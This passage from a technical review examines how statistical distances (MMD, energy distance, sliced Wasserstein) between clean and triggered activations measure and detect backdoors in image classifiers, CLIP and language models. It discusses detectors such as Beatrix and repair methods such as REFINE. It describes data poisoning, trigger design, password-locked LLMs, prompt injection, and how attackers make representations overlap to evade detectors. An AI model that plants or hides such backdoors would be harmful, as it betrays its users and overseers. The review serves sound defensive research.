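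If the calculation used squared distances instead, the same number would mean a gap of about 126 between the two mean vectors, or 1.4 per activation, which is much more plausible. The ED columns may therefore contain the α = 2 version, which measures only differences in means. The printed formula uses unsquared distances, but it also has its signs reversed, so only the code could show which version was used.

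SW1 is the more independent metric, but its values are erratic. The distance from the target class to the nearest other class involves only clean images, so it should hardly depend on which trigger the attacker planted. In PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first-layer values for the four triggers are:

| Trigger | MMD² | ED² | SW1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.16 | 1,795 | 473 |
| Blended image | 0.19 | 2,215 | 310 |
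| SIG | 0.17 | 2,018 | 48 |
| Warp | 0.20 | 2,347 | 156 |

MMD² and ED² vary by less than a third, while SW1 varies almost tenfold. In six CelebA cases, SW1 was larger between two clean sets of the same class than between the target class and its nearest neighbour. For example, with the patch in VGG-11, the first-layer SW1 was 15 within the class and 9 between classes.

Too few random projections could explain the tenfold range in the SW1 baseline, but the baseline's steady values in VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 are evidence against this. For a simple shift, ten projections give a relative error of about 24 percent, so a tenfold range suggests far fewer than ten. That shortage should have made the VGG-11 values vary too, yet they stay between 180 and 211 across the four triggers. Whatever the cause, the smallest of nine noisy distances tends to be one that came out low by chance, which makes the SW1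 baseline easier to exceed.

### The trigger or the picture?

Matching the predicted labels does not remove the difference in content between clean airplanes and poisoned frogs. Xia and colleagues used what Abbasi and colleagues call dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker relabels images of other classes. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the correct labels, so the poisoned training images can be real airplanes. Clean and poisoned training images would then differ much less in content. The difference returns at test time, because the attacker wants the model to classify frogs and trucks as airplanes.

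Image content alone could push the distance above the between-class baseline. Suppose one activation averages 0 for airplanes, 1 for birds and 3 for each of the other eight classes. Birds are then the nearest class to airplanes, at a distance of 1. A clean set drawn equally from all nine other classes averages 25/9, or about 2.8, so it is almost three times as far away, although none of its images has a trigger. The poisoned set in the study is a similar mixture, while the baseline is a single class chosen because it is close.

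The CIFAR-10 pattern fits this explanation. MMD and ED always exceeded the baseline in early layers, which keep much of an image's content. At the last layer, where the network classifies both sets as "airplane", they exceeded it in 13 of 32 comparisons. The pattern could also arise because the network separates the clean classes more strongly in late layers, which raises the baseline. The published distances are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

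A paired comparison would remove most of the effect of image content. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored networks while they run, subtracts the representation of each clean image from the representation of the same image with the trigger. Anything the content contributes equally to both representations cancels. The average of these differences is the gap between the means of the two sets of representations, and an analyst could compute MMD, ED or SW1 between the same two sets.

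The visible square has an effect even in a clean network, so the analyst also needs a network without the backdoor to subtract that effect. For language models, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) defines its problem in terms of a clean base model and its backdoored counterpart. With such a pair, an analyst could compute the clean-to-poisoned distance for the same inputs in both networks. Only the excess distance in the backdoored network would be evidence of what the backdoor training changed.

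Xia and colleagues therefore show that clean and poisoned samples with the same predicted label had clearly different representations in these networks, at all three layers. The distances do not measure how much of that difference the backdoor caused.

### Measurements on newer and larger models

Few published studies apply MMD, ED or SW1 to representations of clean and triggered inputs in larger backdoored models. The closest recent work is *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten attacks on four image datasets using ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, but still a small model. The paper measures how far apart clean and triggered representations are with a cluster score and with DSWD, a variant of the sliced Wasserstein distance that concentrates on directions that separate the two sets.

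The two measures often ranked the attacks differently, so the disagreement between metrics in the 2021 study was not unique to its set-up. Taken together, the measures showed large differences in ResNet18 for patches and blended images, mixed results for warping and another nearly invisible trigger, and smaller differences for attacks designed to avoid separation in the representations.

The rankings also depended on the type of network. Across the eight attacks that Tajalli and colleagues trained on all three networks, Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.73 between ResNet18 and VGG16 but only 0.35 between ResNet18 and ViT-Small, a transformer. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.35 means that about two thirds of the pairs of attacks came in the same order in both networks. A result from four small convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence about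 transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models.

Part of the mismatch came from backdoors that worked poorly in ViT-Small. A backdoor that fails can leave a small distance because the network never learned the trigger, even if the attacker hid nothing. In one ResNet18 that Tajalli and colleagues trained with 0.3 percent poisoned data, for example, the BppAttack trigger produced the target label for only 1 percent of images.

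*TraceGuard* (2026) addresses this concern by comparing weak, intermediate and successful versions of each attack to test whether the separation grows as the attack becomes more effective. The attacks include BadCLIP, which targets models trained on pairs of images and text. The paper uses the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance on one feature at a time, so it does not measure the distance between whole latent representations.

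Other recent papers apply these distances to related questions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes MMD between original and triggered images using features from a separate pretrained InceptionV3 network, so the result measures how visible the trigger is, not its effect in the attacked model. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) computes Wasserstein distances between a language model's last-layer representations to find where its reasoning goes wrong. The calculation is evidently feasible in language models, so a technical barrier does not explain the shortage of backdoor measurements.

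### What other measures show in language models

Most work on backdoored language models relies on plots, similarities or learned features. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, and finds that the representations of different triggers cluster together in the final layer. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and can distort longer distances, so the gaps in such a plot are not a substitute for ED or SW1 values.

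*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in the deeper layers of a backdoored model, harmful prompts with the trigger moved towards benign prompts and away from harmful prompts without the trigger. Whether the distance shrinks or grows with depth therefore depends on which group the triggered prompts are compared with. Poisoned frogs could likewise move towards clean airplanes and away from clean frogs.

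Vector length can also distort distances between language model representations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies why models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begin to behave badly elsewhere. At one layer of a Gemma 3 model, the activation vectors averaged about 62,000 in length and pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance there mainly tracked vector length, with a correlation of 0.99, and its relation to bad behaviour had the opposite sign from cosine distance's. ED, SW1 and a Gaussian MMD computed on the raw vectors could be distorted in the same way, so an analyst should check the lengths before interpreting these distances.

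Even a clear separation between representations may have little to do with how the backdoor works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to continue English prompts in French or German when a trigger appeared. The features they extracted from several parts of each model separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But switching off the features from the attention and feed-forward parts usually didn't stop the model from changing language. Some features from the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers, did control the behaviour.

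### The shape of "poisoned" activations

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared clean and "poisoned" activations in six language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their main experiment, "poisoned" has a different meaning from the one used so far. It refers to prompt injection, which attacks only the input. Each input combines a user's request with a block of retrieved text, and in a poisoned input that text contains an injected second task. Nobody has tampered with the model's training or planted a trigger.

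They used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points. It starts with the points unconnected and links every pair closer than a threshold ε. As ε increases, separate groups merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the ε at which each event happens. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the groups merge at ε = 1 and ε = 4, so the average merging distance is 2.5.

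In all six models, the poisoned activations merged at larger distances on average, which means they were more spread out. They also usually formed fewer, longer-lasting loops. There were exceptions, such as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, where the number of loops showed no consistent direction across layers.

These results cannot replace MMD, ED or SW1, because persistent homology uses only the distances within each set. Moving the three points to 100, 101 and 105 changes none of the merging distances. If the poisoned activations were the clean ones shifted far away, the topological summaries would be identical, but all three statistical distances would be large. The greater spread that Fay and colleagues found would tend to increase MMD, ED and SW1, but the size of the increase cannot be calculated from the summaries. The spread may also reflect the variety of the injected tasks,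 which is again a difference in content.

Fay and colleagues trained a classifier on the topological summaries, and it separated clean from poisoned data perfectly at every layer they tested. However, it classified sets of 4,096 activations, not single prompts. They drew 64 of these sets from each condition, or about 262,000 draws per condition, but the full dataset has only about 62,000 examples. The sets must therefore overlap heavily, and the classifier's training and test data probably shared many prompts. A linear classifier on single activations from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 99.5 percent accurate at the first layer and perfect at the eighth, so telling the prompts apart did not require the shape of the data.

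In a second experiment, which comes closer to a backdoor, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. The password works as a trigger, although it restores the model's ability instead of causing harm. They report the same kind of topological difference between the locked and unlocked states.

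## Can these distances be used to detect poisoned data?

In the comparisons so far, the researchers knew which samples carried the trigger and put them in a separate set. A defender usually has a single set, such as all the training images labelled "airplane", and doesn't know which of them are poisoned, if any. MMD, ED and SW1 each need two sets, so the defender has to find or make a second one.

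The defender can compare the suspect images with a set of trusted airplane photographs. A permutation test can show that the two sets differ, but it doesn't identify the images responsible. If 50 of 500 suspect images are poisoned and the p-value is 0.001, the defender has a reason to distrust all 500. Ranking the images by the witness function gives an order for inspecting them but no natural stopping point. Detecting rare poison also requires very large sets, as the earlier calculations showed.

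A defender with few trusted images can instead split the suspect set in two and measure the distance between the parts, but the split itself creates a distance. Suppose we draw 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution and separate the negative values from the positive ones. SW1 between the two groups is about 1.6, and a permutation test gives its smallest possible p-value. The test is invalid here because we chose the original groups to be different, while the shuffled groups are random. The defender has to apply the same procedure to clean data to find out how large a distance the split produces by itself.

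### Beatrix: a split within each class, followed by MMD

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of MMD to detect poisoned data. Its detector, Beatrix, targets backdoors whose trigger varies between inputs, because many earlier detectors look for a pattern that all poisoned inputs share. Beatrix needs access to the network's activations and a few trusted images of each class, 30 in the main experiments.

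The first step replaces each representation with its Gram matrix. A convolutional layer has n channels, each of which looks for one feature at every position in the image. Let v be the table of activations, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The Gram matrix is

G = v vᵀ.

Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of the sum. These give more weight to the strongest activations. For a layer with 512 channels, orders 1 to 4 give 525,312 different numbers per image.

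Products help because the average of the Gram matrix x xᵀ over a distribution is μμᵀ + Σ, where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Two distributions with the same mean but different variances or correlations therefore have different average Gram matrices. Similarly, adding x² as a feature distinguished the values −1 and +1 from −3 and +3, which have the same mean.

The second step gives each image a deviation score. For every Gram feature, Beatrix finds the median over the trusted images of a class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. A value within 10 MADs of the median counts as zero. A value outside that range counts as its distance beyond the limit, divided by the limit, so a value of 12 with an upper limit of 8 counts as 0.5. The score is the average of these results over all the features. Beatrix then sets a cut-off, for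 example the score that 95 percent of trusted images fall below, and uses it to split the images that the network assigns to the class into an ordinary group and a suspicious one.

The third step compares the two groups with a regularised MMD:

RMMD = MMD² − λ_P‖E φ(X)‖² − λ_Q‖E φ(Y)‖²,

where φ gives the kernel features and λ_P and λ_Q are small constants. Since ‖E φ(X)‖² equals E k(X,X'), the extra terms reduce the weight of the similarity within each group. Ma and colleagues chose this version because it works better when the groups are small and unequal in size. It is negative when the two groups have the same distribution, so its values aren't comparable with ordinary MMD².

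Finally, Beatrix compares the classes with one another. It subtracts the median RMMD over all classes from each class's RMMD, divides the absolute difference by 1.4826 times the MAD over the classes, and flags any class that scores at least e², or about 7.4. This is a sensible safeguard because splitting creates some distance in every class. The comparison fails if the attacker targets most of the classes, since the median then comes from infected classes too.

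### How well it worked

Ma and colleagues planted backdoors with input-specific triggers in 43 networks trained on GTSRB, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and in 10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had a different target class. They also tested networks with ordinary fixed triggers. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of target classes that a method finds (recall) with the share of flagged classes that are targets (precision), and is high only if both are high.

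| Method | GTSRB, fixed trigger | GTSRB, input-specific | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| SCAn | 96.2 | 36.9 | 91.4 | 47.1 |
| Beatrix | 96.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and checks how clearly they separate. SCAn models the clean and poisoned representations as two Gaussians with different means and the same covariance. Both methods worked about as well as Beatrix on GTSRB when the trigger was fixed, but failed when it varied. Beatrix's developers ran these tests themselves, using their own implementations of both rival methods.

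For input-specific triggers, the published percentages correspond to finding 41 of 43 target classes on GTSRB and all 10 on CIFAR-10. The false alarms were 6 of 1,806 clean classes on GTSRB (one in 301) and 2 of 90 on CIFAR-10 (one in 45). At these rates, the confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ or more that Ma and colleagues give a flag, assuming RMMD is normally distributed, is far too high. The false alarm rate may be higher on CIFAR-10 because its median and MAD come from only ten classes.

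An ablation tested whether RMMD mattered by replacing it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between two means relative to the covariance. F1 fell from 91.1 to 75.0 on GTSRB and from 90.9 to 15.4 on CIFAR-10, where this version found only one of the ten target classes. This is good evidence that the choice of distance matters, but not that the kernel's sensitivity to shape is the reason. A covariance matrix estimated from few samples in many dimensions is very noisy, and that alone could make the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. The ablation didn't include plain MMD, ED or SW1.

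The deviation score used for the split also matters. When Ma and colleagues kept RMMD but computed the score with means and variances instead of medians and MADs, F1 on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.5. With the original score, Beatrix still identified the target class when it had only 8 trusted images per class, and when up to 5 of the 30 "trusted" images were poisoned.

### Scoring individual samples

RMMD identifies a class rather than individual images, so Beatrix judges each incoming image by its deviation score, without MMD. On CIFAR-10 with input-specific triggers, it detected 99.0 percent of triggered images, and 95.4 percent of the images it flagged had a trigger. Half of the test images were triggered, so these figures imply that it also flagged about 4.8 percent of the clean images. At the same rates, if only one image in 100 were triggered, only about 17 percent of its flags would be correct.

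Spectral methods also score individual samples, by finding the direction along which the representations of a class vary most and measuring how far each sample lies from the mean along it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned means are Δ apart, poisoning adds ε(1−ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins the means. Suppose Δ is 5 and the variance within each group is 1 in every direction. The added variance is 6.25 at ε = 0.5 but only 0.25 at ε = 0.01. With 500 samples in 512 dimensions, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 4, so the method would find the direction that separates the two groups at ε = 0.5 but a meaningless one at ε = 0.01.

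Methods based on local neighbourhoods can work at much lower poisoning rates. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP model by poisoning only 0.01 percent of its image-caption training pairs, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need 1 to 10 percent. CLIP's training data have no class labels, which rules out any method that works class by class.

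Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, meaning that their nearest neighbours are further away. One of the scores they use is the simplified local outlier factor,

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ dist_k(q)/dist_k(o),

where dist_k(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension of the data around o. In three dimensions, a ratio of 5 becomes 125, because the number of points within a given radius grows with the cube of the radius.

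A poisoned image's SLOF can fall as the poisoning rate rises. Suppose k is 16 and a single poisoned image is 10 units from its 16th neighbour, while each of its clean neighbours is 2 units from its own. Its SLOF is 5. If eight poisoned images are close together in the same place, each has seven poisoned neighbours, which contribute a ratio of 1, and nine clean ones, which contribute 5, so the score falls to 3.25. With 100 poisoned images in the clump, all 16 neighbours are poisoned and the score is about 1, the same as for a clean image.

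More poison makes a set-level distance larger but can make a local outlier score smaller. A defender can partly avoid the smaller outlier score by looking for neighbours within random subsets of the data. A subset of 10,000 pairs contains on average one poisoned pair at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent and 100 at a rate of 1 percent. Increasing k also helps if it exceeds the number of poisoned samples in a clump.

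Cleaning CC3M, a dataset of about three million image-caption pairs, with these local scores takes less than 15 minutes on four A100 processors. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, about 300 pairs would be poisoned. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean pairs would flag about 30,000. Discarding that many clean pairs may be acceptable if the result is a clean training set, but a flag would be poor evidence that any particular image was poisoned.

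### Wasserstein distances in repair

Other defences use these distances to repair a model. Here the defender knows which two sets to compare. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, repair graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. They fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on a small amount of clean data, then train the suspect model to imitate that copy. One part of the training objective matches the features that each layer emphasises. Another uses an order-2 sliced Wasserstein distance to match how the representations change from layer to layer.

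| Parts used | Attack success | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.66% | 91.18% |
| Sliced Wasserstein only | 10.31% | 90.00% |
| Layer matching only | 3.61% | 89.71% |
| Both | 0.62% | 97.50% |

The sliced distance was useful, but it was weaker on its own than layer matching. Its main benefit in this comparison was higher accuracy when the two were combined.

REFINE, by Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), leaves the suspect model unchanged and trains a second network to alter every input before the model receives it. The model may then label an altered image of an airplane "frog", and a fixed table translates that label back to "airplane". The defence cut attack success to below 3 percent for all seven attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet.

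Chen and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about the Wasserstein-1 distance W1 between representations before and after the inputs are altered. The representations here are the scores that the network converts into class probabilities in its final step. The theorem claims that

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W1,

where x̃ is the altered version of x, F gives the K class probabilities, and α depends on how closely x̃ is tied to x.

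The bound is false as stated. Suppose there are two equally likely images, an airplane and a frog, and the alteration turns each into the other. The set of representations is the same before and after, so W1 is zero, yet the prediction changes for both images. The proof fails because it treats the classes whose probabilities change most as fixed, when they can differ from image to image.

A weaker statement does hold, namely that the average probability of any one class changes by at most W1. For example, a defence that reduces the average probability of "airplane" on triggered images from 0.99 to 0.05 must change the scores by a W1 of at least 0.94. As with the other distances, a large W1 doesn't guarantee that the prediction changes. SW1 can't simply replace W1 in the bound, because with ten classes, shifting every score vector by a length of 1 gives a W1 of 1 but an SW1 of only 0.26.

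REFINE's good results aren't evidence for the theorem either, because W1 does not appear in its training objective. Much of the benefit seems to come from the relabelling. Without it, attack success stayed between 63 and almost 100 percent for six of the seven attacks.

### False alarms

A detector built on any of these distances responds to every difference between two sets, and most differences have causes other than poisoning. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses MMD with a permutation test to detect ordinary drift. Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old samples gradually becomes less accurate. Retraining classifiers only when the test detected a change gave accuracy comparable to retraining at regular intervals, with fewer retrainings.

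The alarms were useful for that purpose, but none of them involved a backdoor. A defender who compared this month's inputs with last year's trusted set could get the same alarms and mistake them for poisoning.

A change in the mix of classes has a similar effect. Suppose a trusted set is half airplanes and half frogs, and a clean suspect set is 60 percent airplanes and 40 percent frogs. The MMD between the sets is then exactly a tenth of the MMD between airplanes and frogs, and the same is true of ED and SW1. Poisoning a tenth of the data could produce the same value. Comparing one class at a time removes this effect, but not the effect of a change within a class, such as more fighter jets and fewer airliners.

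Ordinary fine-tuning can also look like tampering. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models that operate software tools. As a control, they trained another model with the same recipe on only the benign half of the data. On one test of tool use, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 8 points lower than the original model, and the control's score fell by a comparable amount. Without the control, this side effect of fine-tuning would have looked like an effect of the backdoor.

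Pallakonda and colleagues measured test scores and the distribution of weights, not MMD, ED or SW1. The same control would work for these distances, because fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's representations. The distance between the original and the suspect model is evidence of a backdoor only if it is larger than the distance between the original and a benign fine-tuned copy. But the defender has to know the training recipe and be able to repeat it.

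### False reassurance

An attacker who controls training can make clean and poisoned representations overlap. This sharply weakens detectors that rely on the difference between them, as Ma and colleagues found for Beatrix. A small distance at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model is clean. The defender should measure other layers as well, but small distances at all of them wouldn't show that the model is clean either.

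The distance can also be small because the defender has no triggered inputs. If the trigger is a white square and none of the test photographs contains one, both sets are clean and the population distance is zero, regardless of how the model would respond to a square. Comparing the suspect model with a repaired copy doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues note that the representations of a backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy hardly differ on clean data, because clean inputs barely activate the backdoor.

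A defender therefore also needs methods that don't depend on a gap between clean and poisoned representations. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to the same class. STRIP blends an incoming image with several others and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger dominates. Both methods can miss attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, STRIP's F1 score was about 92 percent for fixed triggers but less than 30 percent for triggers that varied from image to image.
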